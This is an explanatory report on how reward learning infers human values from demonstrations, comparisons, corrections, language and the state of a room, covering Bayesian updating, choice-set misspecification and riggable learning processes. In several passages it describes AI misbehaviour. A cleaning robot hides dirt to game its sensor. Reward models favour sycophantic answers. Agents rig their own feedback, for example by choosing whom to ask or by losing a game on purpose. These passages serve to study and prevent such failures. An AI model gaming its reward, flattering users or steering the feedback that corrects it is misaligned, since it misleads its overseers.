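# Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, language and everyday behaviour as evidence about human values

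## How a learner infers values from what people do and say

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that uses what people do, choose, interrupt, say and leave lying around to estimate what they want. The estimate is usually a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to situations or courses of behaviour that the person values more. A machine then acts to score well by that rule. Roboticists use reward learning to teach robots household tasks, and chatbot developers use it by asking people to choose between pairs of answers and training a model to predict their choices.

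### Why not write the reward by hand?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward as it gets the mug closer to the sink and negative reward if it breaks the mug. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one complete attempt, such as rolling to the table, gripping the mug, steering round the rug and lowering the mug into the sink. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The reward function scores the trajectory. Some researchers score each step and add up the scores, while others score the trajectory as a whole, and either method works here.

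Writing the grades down is hard. Dharna and colleagues point out that a robot with the goal of minimising visible clutter could satisfy it by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a similar failure. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and can either carry dirt to a bin or drop a rug over it. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not read as dirty. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin, while the policy that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average. A robot trained on the sensor reading alone then scored 23 and also delivered nothing.

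To repair the reward, Osei penalised the robot for each use of the rug and for any dirt it still held at the end, which raised deliveries from zero to two. But those penalties target tricks that Osei already knew about, and the training also relied on 20 recorded episodes of cleaning without tricks. So even with a hand-written reward, the robot learned partly from examples of the right behaviour. Reward learning infers the reward itself from such examples and from other evidence about what people want.

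### Five channels

A feedback channel is a way for evidence about a person's values to reach a learner. This report covers five. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) gives short definitions of several of them, and most of the household examples below come from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020).

In a demonstration, the person performs the task or guides the robot's arm through it, and the learner assumes the performance is good or nearly the best available. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because the learner works backward from the behaviour to infer the reward.

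In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two trajectories or two chatbot answers. Metz and colleagues attribute the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores.

A correction changes something the machine is already doing. If the owner pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, the learner treats the new trajectory as better than the original. Switching the robot off is also a correction. An owner who does this evidently preferred a motionless robot to what it would have done next.

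Language covers instructions and descriptions, such as "Avoid the rug." A sentence has no reward of its own, so the learner needs a rule, called a grounding, that translates the words into behaviour whose reward it can compute.

People give evidence of their values through everyday behaviour without meaning to. If a carpet lies across the shortest path and has no footprints on it, the people of the house have probably been walking round it. If shoes are in a neat row by the door, someone lined them up.

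These channels differ greatly in what they require of a person. A demonstration takes skill, a comparison takes only attention, and the owner of the shoes was not thinking about the robot at all. Metz and colleagues mention that each type may carry its own biases.

### From one choice to a belief

The standard tool for turning any of this into a belief is Bayesian updating. The learner begins with a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each, the prior. When a piece of feedback arrives, it computes for every candidate how probable that feedback would be if the candidate were the person's real reward function. This number is the likelihood. The learner multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

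P(r | choice) ∝ P(choice | r) × P(r)

All the psychology sits in the likelihood, since it depends on how people with given values behave. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann rule, under which people pick better options more often, but not always:

P(choice | r) = exp(β × r(choice)) / Σ exp(β × r(option))

The sum runs over the choice set, the options the designer assumes the person chose among. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. People choose at random when β = 0 and approach perfect rationality as β grows without limit (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

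Suppose the robot can go round the rug (route A) or across it (route B), and the learner considers two hypotheses about the owner. In the first, the owner wants to protect the rug, so A is better than B by 1. In the second, the owner wants the mug delivered quickly, so B is better than A by 1. The learner initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. The owner watches both routes on a screen and clicks on A.

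With β = 1, an owner who wants to protect the rug would click on A with probability e / (e + 1), or about 73%. An owner in a hurry would do so 27% of the time. Because the priors are equal, the click raises the belief in the rug hypothesis from 50% to 73%. With β = 5, the likelihoods are 99.3% and 0.7%, so the same click raises the belief to 99.3%. With β = 0, it leaves the belief at 50%.

The learner can't tell from a click alone which β is right. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that choices depend only on the product of β and the scale of the rewards. If you double every reward and halve β, all the predictions stay the same, so "the right β" has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of reward. But if clicks and demonstrations depend on the same reward function, they share its unit, and the ratio of their coefficients determines how much one counts against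 the other. In the rug example, one piece of evidence at β = 5 shifts the belief exactly as far as five agreeing pieces at β = 1. A designer who sets these coefficients is in effect deciding how many clicks outweigh a demonstration.

Guessing β too high is probably worse than guessing it too low. If the owner really clicks with β = 1 and the designer assumes 5, the learner becomes 99.3% sure after a single click, even though such clicks are wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the guess is too low, the learner mostly just needs more clicks. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gridworld experiments that paired simulated demonstrators, ranging from random to optimal, with a learner that assumed various values of β. There too, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality appeared to do less harm than overestimating it.

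Pitis traces one justification for the Boltzmann rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. Pitis strengthens this condition so that the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two options, and adds that better options must be more likely to be chosen. These requirements force the rule's exponential form only when there are three or more options, so the derivation gives no special support to the rule in pairwise comparisons, where chatbot developers use it most. Pitis also means the argument as advice for designing artificial agents, whereas Luce was describing human choice. Jeon and colleagues defend the rule on different grounds. If a person's choices are nearly the best available on average, the Boltzmann rule is the description of those choices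 that assumes least beyond that.

A known weakness of the Boltzmann rule is that it gives too much probability to ideas that appear in many near-identical options. Suppose someone is choosing among eleven chatbot answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and leaves 9% for the one answer with a different idea. But someone choosing between two equally good ideas has no reason to favour the one with more wordings so heavily.

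### Noise, bias and partial identifiability

If the owner of the rug does want to protect it and keeps choosing with β = 1, about 73 out of 100 clicks go to A and 27 to B. Each click on B cancels one on A, which leaves a surplus of 46 and odds of roughly 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of the rug hypothesis. Errors of this kind are noise, which slows the learner down but can be overcome with more data.

If the screen always shows the route across the rug from a flattering angle, which adds 2 to its appeal, 73 of the 100 clicks go to B even though the owner still cares about the rug. The learner arrives at the same enormous odds for the wrong hypothesis. This kind of error is called bias. Because it points the same way each time, another hundred clicks would make the learner even more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

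*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the distinction to the paid raters who compare chatbot answers. Averaging over many labels weakens the effect of raters' moods if those moods vary independently around a stable judgement. But when working conditions push judgements in one direction for months, the shift can survive the averaging, even among raters who never influence one another. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and does not measure such a shift.

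There is firmer evidence on raters who favour agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised learner with unlimited comparisons. They show that a systematic preference for answers that endorse the user's false belief carries over into the learned reward, so collecting more of the same labels would not remove it. They also tested publicly available reward models on prompts containing a mistaken belief, generating 64 answers per prompt that went along with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The test does not show whether this came from the raters' preferences or from other defects in the reward models.

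Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β cannot account for bias, because it treats every departure from the person's reward function as uniform random error. They had a language model estimate how likely each recorded choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for the suspect ones. Even when biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one in the training data, the resulting chatbots favoured unbiased answers more often than chatbots trained without the adjustment. The labels alone could not have produced this correction, which required a language model that could already recognise bias to some degree.

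People's irrationality need not hinder a learner that models it correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various systematic biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that treated these biases as random noise could do worse than one that ignored the evidence and kept its prior. When the learner had the correct model, most of the biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. Much of the damage therefore comes from misspecification, a mismatch between how people give feedback and how the learner assumes they do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that an adversary can construct small biases that produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error grows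 at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. This gives some support to using a common formalism, since a bad likelihood can be replaced with a better one without giving up Bayesian updating.

Partial identifiability is a different kind of shortfall because it can occur without any error. As Skalse and Abate (2024) put it informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, "there can be multiple different reasons for doing something." An owner who steers the robot round the rug may value the rug, or may know that the robot's wheels are muddy today. Both reasons predict the same route, so each new demonstration multiplies the probabilities of the two hypotheses by the same likelihood. The ratio between them therefore stays where the prior put it, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

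Chan and colleagues give an example from driving. A perfectly rational driver merges in the same way whether they like high speeds or low ones, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A driver who likes speed but plans only a short way ahead starts to overtake, so the observer can infer the preference.

The ambiguity is often harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves what various kinds of data can and cannot determine about a reward function. It notes that ambiguity matters only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different outcomes in the intended use. While its wheels are muddy, the robot can go round the rug without knowing why. Once they are clean, the two possible reasons call for different routes. More demonstrations with muddy wheels won't show which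 route is right, but a single sentence from the owner might.

Channels can differ in how noisy they are, in the direction of their bias and in which reward functions they can distinguish. A learner that pools them usually adopts the shared-reward assumption, that every channel is evidence about the same reward function, and multiplies the likelihoods of the click, the shove and the sentence to form a single belief. Which of these differences does the learner lose by treating the channels as interchangeable in this way?

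## The 2020 proposal to read every kind of feedback as a choice

By 2020 roboticists had methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and instructions, each with its own mathematics. Jeon and colleagues proposed a single formula for all of them. They argue that a person who gives any kind of feedback is choosing one option from a set, often without noticing, and that the choice is roughly the best available under the reward function the person has in mind. They call such feedback a reward-rational choice.

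To use the formula for a new channel, a designer has to supply two ingredients, a choice set and a grounding. The grounding, written ψ, may turn an option into one trajectory or into a spread of possible ones. The likelihood is then

P(choice | r) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(choice))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(option))])

This is the Boltzmann rule, with the addition that the learner scores the behaviour an option stands for. E is the average reward when an option corresponds to several trajectories.

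### Six channels around one rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the recipe on a small grid with a start square, a goal and a rug in between. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: being on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. Each candidate reward function is a set of three weights. To keep the pictures simple, they let β grow without limit, so the learner rules out every set of weights that gives another available option a higher score than the chosen one.

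| Channel | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | The trajectory so far followed by standing still, or the trajectory as planned |
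| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, equally likely |
| State of the room | Every state the room could have been in | All past behaviour that would have led to that state, equally likely |

A comparison between a route round the rug and a route across it rules out half of the candidates, those in which being on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the route round the rug is a choice of that route over every other path on the grid, including paths that stop short of the goal and paths that graze the rug, so it also rules out the candidates in which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good. A correction is nearly as informative about the rug, but it too gives no information about the goal, because every push leaves the end of the trajectory in place.

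The owner can only switch the learner off or let it continue, so the learner can't tell which part of the planned route was the problem or what the owner would have liked instead.

With language, the choice set includes other things the person could have said, so the learner can consider what they didn't say. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The grounding, which links each instruction to the trajectories consistent with it, is cruder. The learner scores "Avoid the rug" by the average reward of all routes to the goal that stay off the rug, including absurd detours. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked why all consistent trajectories should be equally likely, since people also say things like "prefer to avoid water".

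The state of a room took more work to read as a choice than any other kind of feedback. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the idea with a robot that must cross a room containing a vase. The owner, Alice, forgot to mention the vase, but she has been living there and it is still intact. The paper's algorithm simulates the pasts that could have produced this room and finds that an intact vase is much more likely if Alice dislikes breaking vases. The paper also shows the method failing in another room, where the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase is then no evidence of what she wants, and the robot walks straight through it.

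Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the observed room. Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those histories and use the average in the Boltzmann rule, which they acknowledge gives a different answer. In their version, an hour of wandering in circles counts as much as a sensible walk to the door if both leave the carpet clean. Putting this feedback into the same form as the other kinds therefore changes the evidence, even when the designer makes no mistake about the person.

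Still, the recipe has lasted. Metz and colleagues used it in 2025 to write down six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions.

### Adding up the evidence and choosing what to ask

If each signal is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed, the learner can multiply the likelihoods:

P(all signals | r) = P(signal 1 | r) × P(signal 2 | r) × … × P(signal n | r)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. Jeon and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer first wrote a reward by hand that worked in two training set-ups. The learner treated this reward as evidence about 1,371 candidate weightings, many of which reproduced the training behaviour but went wrong in two new set-ups. After the designer improved one trajectory and answered one comparison,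 every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four set-ups.

The robot can use the same likelihoods to choose what to ask next. For each type of question, it computes how far each possible answer would shift its belief, then averages the shifts, weighted by the probability of each answer. This average is the expected information gain, and the robot asks the question with the highest one. When the robot is undecided between two hypotheses about the rug that differ by 1, as before, the expected gain from a click is 0.16 bits at β = 1 and 0.94 bits at β = 5, where 1 bit would remove all uncertainty. So if a designer overestimates the reliability of a channel, the robot will also ask for it too often.

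Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method ignored effort, even though flying a helicopter is much harder than judging a flight. Jeon and colleagues reply in the published version that a designer can easily add a penalty for effort to the formula. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does so, and also accounts for the chance that the person won't answer in the requested format.

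Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight gridworlds, four for learning and four for checking the result. In each of ten rounds, the learner picked the type of question it expected to leave fewer candidate reward functions. The test covered 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. A learner with both ended up with less regret (reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function) than one with demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer rounds than one with comparisons alone.

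A demonstration shows that the person prefers one behaviour to all the alternatives, while a comparison has two possible answers and can at best halve the candidates each time. But the learner can choose a comparison that tests the exact trade-off it is still unsure about. The experiment favoured both kinds of feedback, since the simulated people never made errors and the learner treated every answer as a hard constraint. It favoured demonstrations slightly more, because the selection rule used their average result but the worst result for comparisons.

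Later work supports the ordering under similar assumptions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, for Boltzmann-rational people, collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons by information gain yields at least as much information as the reverse order. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrations narrowed the candidate reward functions most in a gridworld when each kind of feedback was limited to five queries, but that comparisons narrowed them most when queries were unlimited. Neither result shows that the same order would work better with real people, who tire and make mistakes.

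### The locked shortcut

Someone walking from the hall to the kitchen takes the long way round instead of a shortcut over the rug. If the rug is harmless to walk on, the shortcut is worth 3 to them and the long way 1. If the rug matters, the shortcut is worth −1 and the long way is still worth 1. With β = 1, a person who thinks the rug is harmless would take the long way 12% of the time, and a person who wants to protect it would do so 88% of the time. A learner that was 50% sure that the rug matters before seeing this choice is now 88% sure.

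In fact the door to the shortcut was locked. The real choice set contained only the long way, so the person would have taken it whatever they thought of the rug. A learner that uses this choice set gives both hypotheses a likelihood of 1 and stays at 50%. A learner that wrongly includes the shortcut has a bias, which more observations of this kind don't average out. If the door is still locked the next day and the person makes the same trip, it goes from 88% to 98%.

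*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies mistakes about which options a person considered. Its opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer a taste for flashy wrapping and high prices.

They sorted the possible errors by whether the assumed choice set was too small, too large or only partly overlapped with the real one, and by whether the best option was available to the person. Then they simulated people giving demonstrations in four gridworlds with lava, using six random pairs of real and assumed sets for each type of error in each world. The median regret was zero for every type, so most of the errors did not change what the robot did, but the averages differed widely. When the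 best option was available and the robot assumed too many alternatives, regret averaged −0.04, slightly better than if the robot had known the real set. When the sets only partly overlapped and the best option was unavailable, regret averaged 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7.

The bad cases arise when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. In one example, the simulated person had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that other routes were available, all of them shorter and with less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth.

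Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors can cancel out. If the person would give the same feedback from either of two choice sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the reverse, the expected regret is zero, because every harmful mistake is matched by an equally helpful one. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because people overlook things in predictable ways. When the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and the robot didn't know this, regret was 0.67.

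They advise erring on the side of a large assumed choice set. The locked door is an exception. The assumed set there contains the real one and is wrong only because it is too large, but if the rug is harmless, the long way is the worst option in it. A large assumed set offers protection only if the person had at least two options to choose between.

An option can also be missing because the person didn't see it, or look worse in the record than it did at the time. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records often leave out things the clinician could observe, which makes sound decisions look poor and the learned rewards misleading. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention. In one scenario, inferring rewards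 could not capture the driver's behaviour, even when the learner also estimated how random and short-sighted the driver was.

Even when the choice set is correct, the designer must decide how finely to divide it. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route round an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, both similar to the first. The Boltzmann rule predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% still went left. Bobu and colleagues' alternative gives an option less weight the more similar options there are. It predicted no drop, which the data didn't rule out. A robot's possible movements form a continuum, so any list of them will contain clusters of similar options.

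### When signals share a cause

The product rule also assumes that errors in one signal are independent of errors in another. Suppose the owner clicks on the route round the rug and then says "Avoid the rug", and each signal on its own would raise the learner's belief from 50% to 73%. Multiplied together, they raise it to 88%. But the owner may have mixed up two rugs and be protecting the wrong one. If the sentence follows automatically from whatever led to the click, it adds no evidence, and the belief should stay at 73%. If the owner then pushed the robot away and switched it off because of the same mix-up, the product rule would leave the learner nearly certain.

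The shared-reward assumption can fail even when the signals are independent. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a person who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to the cake. Psychologists have also found that people can rank options in one order and price them in a conflicting order, which is hard to explain with a single reward function.

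Multiplication handles such conflicts badly. If the sentence favours toast at 99.3% and the eating favours cake at 99.3%, multiplying and rescaling gives 50% for each, which is what the learner believed before it had any evidence. The result doesn't show that two confident sources disagree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that the result can be worse with many candidates, because every candidate may fit at least one source very poorly, and rescaling the tiny numbers that remain can produce meaningless probabilities.

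They propose that the learner fall back on a broader belief. Their method simulates behaviour that follows sometimes one inferred reward and sometimes the other, in varying proportions, and then looks for reward functions that would explain each mixture. They prove that acting on any of these reward functions is at least as good, by the true reward, as acting on the worse of the two inferred ones. In a toy kitchen where cake and toast both start with dough, the ideal robot makes the dough and then waits until it knows more. Their method came closer to this than simpler ways of combining the rewards, though the robot occasionally did nothing. The extra caution means that the learner gives up some of the information in each source.

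### Choosing a channel is also a choice

Independence fails in a more useful way when several channels are open at once. Suppose the owner switches the robot off as it is about to cross the rug. If the switch was the only way to intervene, the learner can infer that standing still is better than crossing. If the owner could also have pushed the robot onto another route, the learner can also infer that standing still is better than anything a push would have achieved, perhaps because the floor round the rug is wet. A literal reading covers only the options within the chosen channel, so it discards this second piece of evidence.

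Jeon and colleagues call the selection of a channel a meta-choice and model it with the same formula. The person first picks a channel and then picks an option within it. They are more likely to pick a channel that would lead to better behaviour. A separate coefficient, β₀, measures how well the person picks channels.

They tested the idea in a gridworld with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout every possible correction led through lava, so the sensible person used the switch, and a learner that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout a correction was the sensible response, and the learner inferred that reaching the goal mattered because the person had not used the switch. This learner's advantage over a literal one grew with β₀ and disappeared at β₀ = 0, when the person picked the type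 of feedback at random.

The simulated learner knew β₀, but a real one would have to guess it. When Jeon and colleagues had the learner assume that a person chose channels carefully, but the person actually chose at random, the learner's beliefs became badly wrong. They advise dropping the assumption for people who are poor at choosing channels. The choice can also depend on effort and the task, as well as on what the person values. An owner may press the switch because it is closer than the robot's arm. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people in one experiment preferred re-ranking trajectories when the robot had many possible actions and preferred improving them slightly when the task was complex.

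A broader reason for caution about reading intentions into feedback comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which compares learners that take behaviour at face value with learners that assume the person is trying to teach. Suppose a learner sees someone walk on the pavement who would be equally happy on the grass if it were allowed. A literal learner that was 50% sure the grass was forbidden becomes 67% sure. A learner that expects teaching becomes certain, because it assumes a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have walked on it to show that.

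Milli and Dragan prove that a learner that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. The proof first shows that teaching a literal learner works at least as well as behaving ordinarily, since that is the purpose of teaching. It then shows that when the person behaves ordinarily, a literal learner does at least as well as any other, because its model of the person is right. Milli and Dragan also tested both learners on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people knew that a learner would study their route. The literal learner did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach.

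### The case for the recipe

Most of these failures come from a wrong entry in the formula, which shows where the correction belongs. A designer who learns about the locked door can delete one option from the choice set, and the belief returns to 50%. Bobu and colleagues changed the weighting of similar options and kept the Bayesian updating. If the owner clicks carelessly but demonstrates carefully, each kind of feedback can have its own β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines this arrangement. Separate methods for each kind of feedback would rely on the same assumptions, which would probably be harder to see.

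But finding the better entry can be difficult. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can still lead to worse inferences about their reward, so a designer can't just pick the likelihood that fits the data best.

A designer can also keep the shared belief without requiring every signal to be a choice between trajectories. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) still assume one reward function and independent signals, but they write a separate likelihood for each channel. In their model of an emergency stop, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate, so the timing of the stop is also evidence. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the timing only determines where the robot comes to rest. Baur and colleagues warn that converting all feedback into one intermediate form, such as preferences, can hide information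 specific to a channel.

Some NeurIPS reviewers doubted that the unification made anything new possible. One wanted it to work like a periodic table, where the gaps point to undiscovered methods. According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the reviewers agreed after discussion that it helped compare existing methods and that the meta-choice was a new and useful insight. Jeon and colleagues write that the formalism won't apply to all types of feedback. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

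The shared-reward assumption is harder to correct than a choice set or a β, because the same r appears in every factor of the product. Each channel's likelihood could be allowed to distort r in its own way, so that Alice's words overstate her liking for toast and her meals overstate her liking for cake. The designer would then have to specify the distortions, and many combinations of distortion and underlying value would fit her words and meals equally well.

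## A child asks its parents about a career, and learning becomes a map from histories to beliefs

Jeon and colleagues require a designer to explain every signal as a choice the person made. A formalism from the same year, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), has no such requirement. It defines a learning process as any rule that takes the whole record of an interaction and returns probabilities over reward functions. Careful Bayesian updating on a model of the owner qualifies, but so does believing the first person the robot meets, or believing whatever is written on a particular piece of paper, even if the robot wrote it.

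The definition is this broad because the paper is about machines that learn their reward function while already pursuing it. Developers more often learn a reward first and then train a machine to maximise it. If a machine does both at once, its actions influence the feedback that determines what counts as success, so it can score well by steering that feedback towards an easy goal.

Write a for an action and o for the observation that follows it. A complete history, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, is everything that happened up to the end of the interaction. The learning process, ρ, consists of the probabilities

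P(R | h, ρ)

for every reward function R and every complete history h. The machine picks the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

Here ξ is the machine's prior over environments, the different ways the world might respond to the machine's actions. A policy can raise this value by scoring well under a given reward function, or by producing a history that selects a reward function that gives higher scores.

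### Two parents and two careers

In the paper's running example, a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10 under R_B, the banker's reward function, while medicine has a reward of 1 under R_D, the doctor's. Whichever parent answers, the child assigns probability 1 to R_B if the answer is "banker" and to R_D if it is "doctor".

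That map stays the same throughout. Only the child's prior beliefs about the parents vary.

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of R_B after asking the mother | Chance of R_B after asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
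| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the question has an answer before the child opens its mouth, and asking either of them reveals it. A process is uninfluenceable if it works like this, by learning a fact about the environment that the learner's actions can't change. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

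P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

where μ is an environment. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the child is in. Here η assigns R_B to the environment where both parents say "banker" and R_D to the one where both say "doctor".

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. A process is unriggable if no policy can push the expected outcome of learning in a particular direction like this. For every history so far, h_m, the sum

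Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h), where e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

must be the same for every policy π. The term e(h) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. For the child with the disagreeing parents, the sum is R_B under one policy and R_D under the other.

With all four combinations equally likely, the sum is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But there is no fact for the child to learn. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of R_B without knowing the father's view, so η must assign R_B to every environment that fits her answer, including this one. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of R_D, so η must also assign R_D to this environment, which contradicts the first assignment.

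Rigging can also lead a learner to choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. A child who knows how the parents will answer still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet by either reward function, the child would have done better without the reduction. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never makes such a choice. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the optimal policy to make one.

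### Reversing the goal without moving the average

Unriggability resembles a property of evidence. A Bayesian can't expect a test to raise the probability of a hypothesis, because the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, average to the current probability. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls the equivalent property for values "conservation of expected ethics".

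He was examining a proposal he credits to Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, in which agents learn their values instead of receiving them from a programmer. One mistake he finds in such formulas, including Dewey's, is in how the agent judges its own future. His example is an agent that is 50% sure it should value baking cakes and 50% sure it should value causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right. If it judges its future actions by its present, divided values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. It does ask if it judges each future by the values it would hold in that future, because asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

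Armstrong also found that conservation on average is too weak. In the 2020 paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides. The probability of wanting white to win is ½ either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and lose on purpose.

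The average doesn't show how the swap changes the probabilities for each result of the coin toss. Given heads, it changes the probability of wanting white to win from 1 to 0. In 2015 Armstrong proposed requiring conservation to hold given any fact about the world, which would exclude the swap. An earlier post, *uninfluenceable agents*, similarly describes uninfluenceability as being unriggable "in all background info about the universe".

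The two properties are nevertheless close. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The follow-up post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The child's experience is the same as before, but now there is a fact to learn, namely the ghost's opinion. The post adds that the version without the ghost is fragile. If the child learns from the mother's diary that she favours banking, the process becomes riggable, because asking her leads to R_B for certain while the father's answer is still 50-50. Finding the ghost's diary would shift both answers equally.

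The counterpart has the same expected reward functions and therefore the same optimal behaviour, so an uninfluenceable version of the chess agent would also deliberately lose the game. Neither property guarantees that a learner has the right goal. Osei's cleaning robot satisfies both definitions, because no feedback could change its reward, yet it learned to hide dirt under the rug.

### Evidence that the learner helps to make

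A history is a list of actions and observations. It doesn't record whether the mother said "banker" because she thinks it's the better career or because the child begged her to, and a learning process can treat the two answers alike. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish feedback caused by the person's values from feedback caused by the learner's own actions.

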